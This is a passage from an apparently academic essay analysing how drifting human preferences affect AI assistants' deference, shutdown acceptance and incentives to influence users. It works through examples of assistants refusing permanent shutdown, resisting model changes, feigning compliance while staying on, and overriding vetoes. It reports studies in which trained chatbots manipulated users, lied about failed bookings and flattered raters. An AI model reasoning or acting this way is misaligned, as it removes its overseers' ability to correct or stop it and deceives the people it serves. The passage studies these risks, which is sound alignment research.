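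If the decision can wait, the assistant does better to ask her later. In the table's five-week case, letting her decide when the consequences are due is worth 0.301 at a persistence of 0.953, compared with 0.173 for asking today. At a persistence of 0.5, it is worth 0.399, compared with 0.012. Drift is then a reason to defer again, and it gives the assistant a reason to pay extra for a refundable booking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* similarly suggests reducing human error by having people approve a long plan one small step at a time, although the number of questions grows with the length of the plan.

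Heitzig and Potham (2025) go further in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Partly because preferences change, their robot forms no beliefs about what people actually want and tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within people's reach. They expect such a robot to avoid irreversible changes. It would presumably keep the booking refundable too, though it has no estimate of her taste that could lead it to defer to her.

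Some decisions can't wait, however. Someone has to plant fruit trees years before they bear fruit, and an assistant that trusts its forecast of the owner's future tastes has little reason to ask which trees she would like today.

### Reports, pauses and permanent shutdown

An owner can correct the assistant by telling it what she currently wants, switching it off, or having its model changed. Drift in her preferences affects these corrections very differently.

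Readings of her current preferences stay useful as long as those preferences keep changing. If her taste were fixed, then after a year of weekly readings the next one would reduce the assistant's expected squared error by only about 0.0004. With q at 0.04, each reading reduces it by 0.04, about 110 times as much, in the tenth year as well as the first.

A useful report may still move the assistant's estimate only slightly. In that example the assistant gives the latest reading a weight of 18%, so an owner who wants her food one point milder moves its estimate by only 0.18 points. She could get what she wants today by reporting a change about five and a half times as large. Benavoli and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best for her in a single round if she can either rank the options correctly or say that she can't tell them apart. They also note that when random noise distorts her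 choices, a misleading message can sometimes help her. An owner who learned to exaggerate would make her future reports harder to interpret.

Shutdown is harder for the assistant to accept, and how hard depends on whether it is permanent. Suppose that perfectly matched help would be worth A more to her each week than managing on her own, and that any mismatch takes away the square of the assistant's error. On average it takes away V, the variance that remains after the week's reading. If the only choices are to carry on for ever or to stop for ever, the assistant accepts permanent shutdown only if

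V > A.

When r is 1, V is 0.181 for q = 0.04 and 0.618 for q = 1. An assistant whose help is worth more than V will refuse, even though it is uncertain about her every week. The problem of fully updated deference can therefore arise even if the assistant never finishes learning, as long as it expects its help to be worth having despite the errors.

Progress in AI would tend to push both sides of the inequality away from deference, because a more skilled assistant has a larger A and one with better evidence has a smaller V. If r falls to 0.01, for example, V falls to 0.008. Faster drift can't always compensate. If her taste varies around a known average, the assistant can always cook for that average, so V never exceeds the long-run variance of her taste. Once A is larger than that variance, no amount of drift will make permanent shutdown acceptable.

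Replacement changes the comparison because A then measures the assistant's advantage over its successor. Thorstad describes an experiment that fits this, at least on the surface. Some leading language models had kept working on a task after a warning that the next step would shut them down. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models that the shutdown was to make way for a more capable system, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers only explained how to comply, so the models may have needed clearer instructions. The models weren't assistance agents, and the result is weak evidence about how one would behave.

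Even when V is greater than A, the assistant can usually do better by staying on and doing nothing than by switching off permanently. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows this with a game of 100 rounds and two actions, a and b, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes a, and the person tells it to shut off. It would comply in a one-round game, but here it skips the round so that it can propose b in the next one.

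The post fixes this by giving the person a third answer, "wait". She tells the robot to wait if b would be worth something to her. If she tells it to shut off, it can infer that nothing it might propose later is worth having, so it has no reason to refuse.

That inference fails when preferences drift. Suppose a and b are both worth −1, the robot has proposed each of them, and the person has told it to shut off. Let the value of b have a 1% chance of switching sign each round. If the robot stays on and proposes b in each of the remaining 98 rounds, and she approves it whenever it is worth 1, they can expect to earn about 28 points. The robot could learn from her order what she wanted at the time, but not how her preferences would change later. So although adding "wait" makes the robot willing to shut off for good when preferences are fixed, drift removes that willingness.

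A temporary stop is much easier to justify, because the assistant has to trust her judgement only about the near future. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. The dog's preference for eating it is unconditional, and the request gives the dog a reason to let go. Dropping it this time doesn't commit the dog to never picking anything up again.

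Suppose the assistant's work is usually worth 1 a week to its owner, but she orders it to stop, which reveals that the work is currently worth −1. If ρ is 0.953, the assistant expects the value to be back above zero after fifteen weeks, so its best response is to stop for fifteen weeks and then start again. If her preferences did not drift, its best response would be to stop permanently.

How strongly the assistant objects to a permanent shutdown depends on its discount factor, the number by which it multiplies value for each further week of delay. If its only alternative is to work straight through the bad period, a factor of 0.999 makes carrying on worth about 958 points, so it refuses the shutdown. With a factor of 0.9, carrying on is worth about −4 points, so it accepts. If the designers set the factor wrongly, the owner cannot correct it by telling the assistant about her tastes. Carey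 lists such errors among those that could make an agent ignore a shutdown order.

A pause can also become a permanent shutdown if nobody switches the assistant back on. With the factor of 0.999, the fifteen-week pause gains about 7 points over working straight through, but never restarting would lose about 965, so the assistant would reject the pause if it thought the chance of staying off was more than 0.7%. It would do even better to stop working but keep itself running. To her this might look like compliance, but her switch would no longer work.

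### Changing the assistant's model

An assistant may be unable to learn that someone has become a vegetarian for good. If its model has tastes always drifting back to a fixed average, it will treat her new diet as an unusually large fluctuation. With ρ at 0.953, it will expect half the change to wear off in about fourteen weeks, so it may serve her vegetables tonight but order lamb for the summer. Telling it that the change is permanent won't help if the model can't represent a permanent change, so the manufacturer would have to alter the model.

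The assistant has no reason to welcome the alteration, because it judges the change by its present model. Suppose it is sure that q is 0.04, and the manufacturer wants to change q to 1 so that the assistant responds faster. Under its present model, the assistant would then overreact to noise, and its average squared error after each reading would rise from 0.181 to 0.454. But if the manufacturer is right about q, the error is already 2.14 and the change would reduce it to 0.62.

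Uncertainty about q would help, because an assistant that gave some probability to both values could treat the manufacturer's request as evidence about which was right. But the same difficulty would then apply to the assistant's fixed assumptions about which values of q are possible and what sort of drift they describe. Carey argues that full protection through this approach would require the system to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

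A separate check on the model's predictions could catch some of these errors. If q is really 1 and the assistant believes it is 0.04, the variance of its forecast errors will be about 3.4 times what the model predicts. A rule like the one Milli and colleagues tested could detect this and make the assistant obedient until someone fixed the model. The rule would have to keep running, because the owner's tastes might start to change faster long after the first ten rounds.

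Carey gives an example that such a check would miss. A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the agent treat both as the same action, and it always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. The agent passes the check because its predictions of her orders look perfect. If the better action is to shut down, the agent can ignore every shutdown order and still find nothing wrong with its model.

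## Which moment's preferences the assistant serves

When the assistant refuses to cancel the groceries, it puts the preferences the woman will have next week ahead of the ones she has today. Once θ changes, someone has to decide which moment's preferences count, and that decision also determines whether the assistant gains by changing θ.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* begins with an example. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant can obey the earlier Alice or the later one. As the example continues, the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling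 content. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, warned in 2019 that an AI trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

### A model with changing rewards

Like an assistance game, the paper's model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a set S of world states, a set A of AI actions and a set Θ of possible values of θ. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including her beliefs and moods. A transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next state and next θ, and takes the place of D in an assistance game with drift. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

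The person no longer takes actions of her own, and the AI knows all the reward functions and how its actions change θ. The model adds that any θ can evaluate any action, including one taken while the person holds a different θ. People have preferences of this kind. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

A modeller could instead treat θ as another feature of the world and let the reward depend on its current value, but that would mean choosing real-time reward without arguing for it.

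The paper calls a model normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to hold. To rank policies in such a model, the designer has to choose an objective that scores whole histories of states, actions and preferences.

A policy influences the person if it changes the probability distribution over the paths her θ could follow, compared with an AI that always takes a "no operation" action. A policy that only keeps her preferences steadier than they would otherwise have been therefore counts as influence. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her, even if the influence is only a side effect. For example, an objective that rewarded an AI for behaving randomly would create this incentive if random behaviour happened to influence her.

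Doing nothing can be hard to define. For an assistant that has cooked every night for a year, it could mean serving the usual menu or leaving the owner to cook for herself, and her tastes might develop differently in each case. The paper assumes that a suitable "do nothing" action exists, and advises extra caution about influence where one is hard to define.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his usual self. His evaluation of each action depends on which Bob he is:

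| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, leaving Bob alone for H steps is worth 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step is worth −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Over two steps, leaving him alone is worth more (20 versus 0). Over three, showing him conspiracy theories is worth more (100 versus 30), and the difference grows by 90 with each further step.

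The example has no off switch, but we can infer from its numbers what adding one would do. Suppose the AI proposes ten steps of conspiracy theories, and Bob can veto the plan and be left alone for all ten. By his present preferences, the plan is worth −1,000 and being left alone is worth 100, so he correctly vetoes it. But an AI that serves real-time reward values the plan at 800, so its incentive to defer is Δ = 100 − 800 = −700. It would do better to bypass him, and would need to do so only once, because he wants the content from the second step on.

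Being uncertain about θ would not make this AI defer. Suppose it doesn't know whether Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. If he is, ten more steps are worth 1,000 and leaving him alone is worth −10. The plan is better whether or not he is one, so nothing the AI could learn about this from his decision would change its choice. The AI might also be unsure whether the content would win him over, which affects what the plan is worth. But Bob as he is now would veto the plan either way, so the AI can't learn from his veto whether the content would work.

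The grocery assistant overruled its owner because it expected her feelings to change on their own, whereas the AI here overrules Bob because it can cause the change that will make him approve. If an action takes effect immediately and doesn't change later preferences, as a single dinner might not, maximizing real-time reward again means respecting the person's present veto.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob gains far more than he loses, and it would be wrong to deny him this because of his present distaste. According to the paper, adding the numbers assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and it isn't clear how anyone could establish that. Letting Bob defend himself by reporting a larger loss wouldn't help either. If his present self could raise his number until influencing him was no longer worthwhile, his later self could raise his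 own in response, and so on without end.

In a second example from the paper, influencing the person is harder to defend. Her original self values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while her changed self values them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But the changed self's reward is 20 higher at each step whatever the AI does. Over ten steps, leaving her alone gives a total reward of 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping gives 185. An AI that maximizes real-time reward would therefore influence her, even though both selves would veto it.

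The paper also includes a version of Bob's story with different characters and exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many readers will side with the energised Diana but with the original Bob. No objective that depends only on the numbers can produce both results, because it will treat the two cases alike. A designer could still have the AI honour whatever veto the present person gives, which would protect Bob but would also let the tired Diana block the nudges she wants when energised.

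### Serving the preferences she started with

The initial reward objective judges everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This avoids relying on later preferences, which the AI may have produced. It protects Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because an AI that serves that preference never shows him any.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI instead shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he happens to recover and asks it to stop, it shows him more and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, because this is still worth 100 by his initial preferences. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not fix this, since once he has been turned back, he will again say he wants the content.

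Some training methods come close to this objective. In reward modelling, developers first learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train an AI to maximise it. If a therapy chatbot learned such a function from a patient who approved of his own unhealthy thought patterns, it might keep encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An assistant that learns its owner's θ in the first month and treats it as fixed has the same fault.

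Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he doesn't pursue this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, which makes him stop wanting to. It then has to keep encouraging him, which gives him a reward of −10 per step under his new preferences. This could be arbitrarily bad for him, since replacing −10 with any lower number wouldn't change what the assistant does.

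Derek would have approved the plan when it began. He objects later, but the assistant has a reason to ignore him because it serves the preferences he had at the start. Under real-time reward, the assistant would have left him alone. Real-time reward therefore gives the wrong result for Bob and the right one for Derek, and initial reward does the opposite if both start as described.

### Longer horizons

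In Bob's case, influence pays from the third step. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that something similar happens in a whole class of models under real-time reward. The model must have these properties:

- It has finitely many states and actions, and exactly two reward functions, one of which the person holds at the start.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The person changes to the other reward function only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach.
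- She can never change back.

Suppose that, once she has changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that never changes her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes her. The proof relies on the AI reaching the change in a limited number of steps, so her loss on the way is finite, while the gain afterwards keeps growing with the horizon.

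For example, suppose an assistant gets its owner 6 points a week with her present tastes and would get her 7 if she came to like simpler food. Changing her tastes would lose 30 points through complaints and uneaten dinners, so it raises the total reward if the assistant looks more than thirty weeks ahead. The theorem uses undiscounted rewards, but the same trade-off appears with discounting. If the 30 points are lost at once, the change raises the discounted total whenever the weekly discount factor is above 30/31, or about 0.968. At 0.999, the factor at which the assistant refused permanent shutdown, it would also have an incentive to change her tastes.

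Bob's example falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, so influence can be worthwhile even when the change isn't one-way. The last condition also excludes an owner whose tastes keep drifting by themselves. If an outside event had a 5% chance of undoing the change each week, the extra point a week would last twenty weeks on average, too short to make up for losing 30 points. At 1%, it would last a hundred weeks on average, and changing her tastes would be worthwhile again. Fast drift from outside causes can therefore remove the incentive to steer her, unless the assistant can also keep her new tastes in place.

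Making an AI look only one step ahead doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, because some influence is rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system can show its users clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube's engineers explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

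It may also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and engineers keep retraining the predictor on the results. Each choice looks short-sighted, but the paper shows that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that maximizes session length, including any influence on the viewer that lengthens the session.

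### Eight objectives and the present veto

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives. The middle column of the table summarises its findings. The last column goes beyond the paper, with an analysis of a case in which a person vetoes an action and is right to do so by her present preferences.

| Objective, and whose preferences count | Does it reward influence? | Does it respect a present veto? |
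|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: those she holds at each moment | Often, especially over long horizons | Not if later gains outweigh it |
| Final reward: those she holds at the end | Yes, more freely than any other | Only if she would still agree at the end |
| Initial reward: those she held at the start | Sometimes, and it can lock her in | Only if she hasn't changed her mind since |
| Natural-shifts reward: those she would have had without the AI | Sometimes, as with Derek | Only if she would have objected without the AI's influence |
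| Constrained real-time reward: those she holds at each moment, with influence forbidden | No | Usually, but her later preferences can still outweigh it |
| Myopic reward: those she holds now, for one step only | Sometimes, as with clickbait | Yes |
| Privileged reward: one set that the designer selects | Sometimes, even away from that set | Only if it fits the designer's selection |
| ParetoUD: all those she could come to hold | Only if none of her possible selves would be worse off than without the AI | She has no reason to veto the whole plan, but could object to a step |

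Final reward is the most dangerous of these for Bob. Even if the AI acts only once, its best action is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because Bob judges the action by the preferences it has just given him. The paper suggests that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them in the answer itself.

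Only myopic reward reproduces the conditions of the one-round off-switch game, in which the preferences behind the person's decision also determine the payoff. An assistant that maximizes myopic reward respects her veto but does not plan ahead, so it would have no reason to plant fruit trees or pay extra for a refundable booking. A veto also does not protect her from influence that she welcomes at the time, such as clickbait.

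ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is named for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", which means that the AI's policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to hold. This can permit a good deal of influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But for Bob and Diana, only inaction qualifies. The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

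*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing an AI some influence over a person's preferences, but limiting it. It compares the path of those preferences under the AI with their path under a baseline policy, which in some settings could be minimal intervention. It limits the shift at each step, and it also limits the total shift because many small steps can add up to a large change. If the total limit were zero, it would work much like the constraint in the table. With a higher limit, an assistant serving real-time reward could still use the entire permitted shift to make its owner easier to please.

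The AI in the paper's model faces all these difficulties even though it knows every reward function and how its actions affect θ. If preference drift kept an assistant permanently uncertain, the assistant would therefore still face the same choice of objective.

### Evidence from trained systems

In simulation, recommender systems have learned to change simulated users' preferences without being instructed to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle of content types. All the users began near the same direction, but users in two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them better there. Users also tended to adopt whatever preferences the available content made convenient.

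The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run. They then scored the same recommendations in three ways: by the preferences users held at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked content at random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random content |
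|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove users into one small region of the circle. They were highly engaged there, but the content had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The short-term recommender moved them the same way, though less strongly. Training on all three scores kept users much closer to where they had started or would have gone on their own, and reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unrestricted long-term recommender.

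Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and they point out that not every real setting does this. The simulation shows that ordinary training can find such an incentive when one exists, but not how common these incentives are. The simulated users were easier to engage when their choices were more predictable, like the household owner with settled habits.

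Language models can learn to influence people too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use or theft by users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful advice, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave the others appropriate advice.

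In much of this experiment, the chatbot exploited preferences that users already had. In one setting closer to Bob's, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always leads to a good experience.

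In another setting, the chatbot resembled an assistant that keeps its owner from wanting to correct it. Users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and they gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour.

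Williams and colleagues also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it suggests that an assistant's stated concern for its owner's welfare is poor evidence that it should overrule her. The experiment had no real users, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably, so the experiment doesn't test Theorem 1's prediction about long horizons.

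Training with simulated audiences has produced similar results. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. When the feedback included the audience's reasons, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in the other model's posts, which became less common. In the dynamic-reward model, θ includes beliefs, so a false claim that wins a sale changes θ.

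El and Zou then showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the gains in persuasiveness carried over from simulated buyers to human ones, at least for sales. A choice between two descriptions can't show whether repeated exposure would change what people want.

Companies already train chatbots to increase engagement among real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through fifteen versions. In seven-day trials between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much each active user engaged. One version scored 2.9% lower on that measure, although the model that predicted people's preferences had rated it unusually highly. The trials measured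 engagement, not preferences, so a rise over seven days could mean that the characters suited people's existing tastes better or that they had started to change those tastes. The two have very different implications for someone who might later want to stop.

The best evidence about real users' values comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received more approval than average. The study didn't vary Claude's behaviour, so it can't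 show that training on ratings caused the harm. People may simply like handing over some decisions.

Some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up records what a user thinks at the time, so a system trained only on such ratings would learn nothing from regret that came later.

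## When the assistant gains from holding preferences still

The recommenders and chatbots in those experiments moved people towards a particular kind of content or a risky habit. An assistant may also gain just by slowing changes in its owner's preferences, without favouring any direction. It could cook from the same twelve recipes, never mention the new Thai restaurant and suggest only films like those she has already seen. This makes next month's tastes more like this month's without pushing her towards mild or spicy food.

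Stabilizing the person means acting so that her preferences change less than they otherwise would. Whether this raises the assistant's reward depends on the task, as the weekly model illustrates with invented numbers. Her taste θ again follows a random walk with drift variance q = 0.04, and each week's reading of it has noise variance r = 1.

### What a steady owner is worth

Suppose the assistant chooses a, the spiciness of dinner, and the pair lose (a − θ)². The best choice is the assistant's average estimate of θ, so the expected loss each week is V, the variance left after that week's reading. Under endless drift, V stays at 0.181. If each week counts for 95% as much as the one before, the total loss is 0.181/(1 − 0.95), or about 3.6.

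Now let the assistant stop the drift today, wherever her taste happens to be. From then on, every reading describes the same fixed quantity. A variance of 0.181 is a precision of about 5.5, and each reading adds 1 to the precision, so the total loss is

Σₙ 0.95ⁿ / (5.5 + n) ≈ 1.35.

Stopping the drift saves about 2.3, so the assistant would give up anything worth less than that to stop it, including a few of her favourite meals. The table shows how the saving depends on the assistant's patience and its evidence.

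| Assistant | Loss if drift continues | Loss if drift stops now | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.62 | 1.35 | 2.27 |
| More patient (discount factor 0.999) | 181 | 4.7 | 176 |
| Better evidence (r = 0.01) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Stabilizing her preferences is far more attractive to a patient assistant, which gives something up once and then benefits for years. Better evidence makes stabilizing nearly worthless, because an assistant that can see what she wants this week has little reason to care whether she wanted the same thing last week.

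Similarly, when preferences change abruptly, the agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* makes at most one mistake per switch if it gets feedback after each error. Preventing a switch therefore avoids at most one mistake.

An assistant has another reason to narrow its owner's preferences when she can't express them all. In one of the games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse, the owner has one of three possible preferences each round but only two signals, and the pair score a point whenever the assistant guesses her preference correctly. If all three preferences are equally common, even the best code lets the assistant guess correctly in only two-thirds of rounds on average. If it could keep one of them from ever arising, it would always guess correctly, gaining an average of a third of a point per round.

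Stabilizing her preferences also weakens the assistant's reason to defer. Under drift, its uncertainty about her preferences at the start of each week has a standard deviation of 0.47. Twenty weeks after the drift stops, that has fallen to about 0.2. For a meal the assistant expects to be worth 0.5 to her, the highest error rate at which it would still let her decide drops from 6% to about 0.07%. The assistant also becomes less willing to accept permanent shutdown. It would do so only if V exceeded the weekly value of perfectly matched help, and V has fallen from 0.181 to 0.039.

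So drift can keep the assistant deferential only if the assistant can't easily slow it. The assistant in this example stops the drift to cook better dinners, not to escape correction, but it loses its reason to defer as a side effect.

### When stronger preferences pay

With squared mismatch, every taste is equally easy to satisfy, but in other tasks the assistant can achieve more when the owner has strong preferences. Suppose the assistant picks which of two football teams to put on television each week, a = 1 for the first or a = −1 for the second, and the match is worth θ·a to the owner. She supports the first team if θ is positive and the second if it is negative. θ is currently zero, and the assistant knows it.

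Without drift, no match will ever be worth anything to her. With q at 0.04, she gradually comes to care about one team or the other. The assistant tracks her preference through its weekly readings and can expect a discounted total of about 10. If her preference drifts four times as fast, the total is about 22. This assistant gains by making her change faster, whichever team she ends up supporting.

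The two cases differ in how much a perfectly informed assistant could achieve for a person with a given θ. With squared mismatch, this maximum is zero for every θ, so drift can only add errors. With the football matches, it is |θ|, which is lowest when the person is indifferent and rises in both directions, so drift raises it on average. The assistant can also ignore the drift without losing anything, because a random walk doesn't change the average of θ.

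Deference does better here at first. In the first week, only the owner knows which team she has begun to like, so all the value of the match comes from letting her decide. By the hundredth week, the assistant could get about 97% of that value by choosing for her. It is more uncertain about θ than at the start, but she has become such a strong fan that the uncertainty hardly matters.

Heating, salt and the volume of the radio resemble the dinner case. Someone who likes a room at 19 degrees is no harder to please than someone who likes it at 22, and both dislike a room that is too warm or too cold for them. Music, sport, shopping and politics are closer to the football case, at least for a system that earns more from a devoted follower than from a mildly interested one. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over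 a single weekend.

The same paper reviews evidence that choosing an option often makes people value it more, especially when their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. If so, the football assistant may be able to amplify preferences most easily where it would gain most from doing so.

Some systems have both incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a recommender that gets more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

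*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows that amplifying a preference can take very little skill. It represents a user's preference and each item as directions in space. Her rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, her preference moves towards the item if she liked it and away if she didn't, in proportion to the rating. A recommender can therefore maximise her long-run ratings just by finding one item she likes slightly and showing it repeatedly. If she starts by rating it 0.1 and the step size is also 0.1, her rating is about 0.74 after 25 showings and above 0.99 after 50.

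The rating can't go above 1, so once a recommender has shifted the user's preferences enough to get that rating, it gains nothing by changing them further. If her preferences then began to drift on their own, the recommender would do better to hold them still.

Dean and Morgenstern consider maximising ratings too easy to be interesting, so they ask how a recommender could keep preferences roughly where they started. It can show a suitable mixture of items, provided that the catalogue is varied enough. They present this as a way to avoid manipulating users, which is reasonable in their model because preferences change only in response to recommendations. But if a user is also changing for her own reasons, a recommender with the same objective would cancel those changes too.

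### A difference that choices do not reveal

An assistant that learns from its owner's choices may be unable to tell which of the two incentives it ought to have. Expanding the dinner reward gives

−(a − θ)² = 2aθ − a² − θ².

The last term doesn't contain a, so it doesn't affect which dinner she prefers. It also cancels out of the usual model of human error, in which the chance of each choice depends on differences in reward. An owner whose reward is 2aθ − a² would therefore order the same dinners and make the same mistakes as one whose reward includes the last term.

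Dropping the last term nevertheless reverses the assistant's interest in her drift. With the full expression, the assistant would give up as much as 2.3 to stop the drift. Without the last term, it would give up as much as 12.9 to keep the drift going, because a perfectly matched dinner is then worth θ², which makes strong tastes worth more than weak ones.

Choosing between the two rewards requires deciding whether a well-fed week with one set of tastes is worth as much as a well-fed week with another. The same comparison caused trouble with the two Bobs and the conspiracy theories. Her ordinary orders provide no evidence about it, but her decisions about whether to change her tastes might. For example, she might sign up for a cookery course because she wants to care more about food.

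### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to classify such cases. In the paper, an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. The learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability that depends on h, the complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

Learning is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Writing μ for the possible environments, this means that

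P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's only task is to find out which environment it is in.

Unriggable learning meets a weaker condition. From any point in the history, the average of the reward functions that the agent will end up with must be the same whatever policy it follows. The agent may be able to affect what it learns, but it can't change this average. Learning is riggable if the agent can change the average through its choice of policy.

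Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is the easier goal, worth 10 against 1. The class depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Class | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | It reveals a settled fact |
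| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | It decides whose answer counts, without changing the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | It decides the career |

In the third version, the child asks the mother. Suppose asking her carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get with the father's answer, even though asking him would have been better under either goal taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does make one.

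Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. The learning is still unriggable because each goal keeps its probability of one half. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

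Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the money and scored the outcome as 4.9, though the outcome was worth −0.1 under the correct goal. An assistant could likewise avoid asking its owner a question if it expected the answer to make its job harder.

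Preference drift that no one in the household can affect belongs in the first class, because the whole path of θ is then a fact about the world.

The football assistant belongs in the second. It can change how fast θ moves but not which way, so m, the average of θ, stays the same. The average reward function for the matches is m·a, so it stays the same too, and the learning is unriggable. The learning is still influenceable, because θ stays at zero in every environment if the assistant stops the drift and moves away from zero if it doesn't, so no fact about the environment alone determines the reward. The dinner assistant also leaves the average of θ unchanged, but that isn't enough to make its learning unriggable, because the definition concerns the average reward function.

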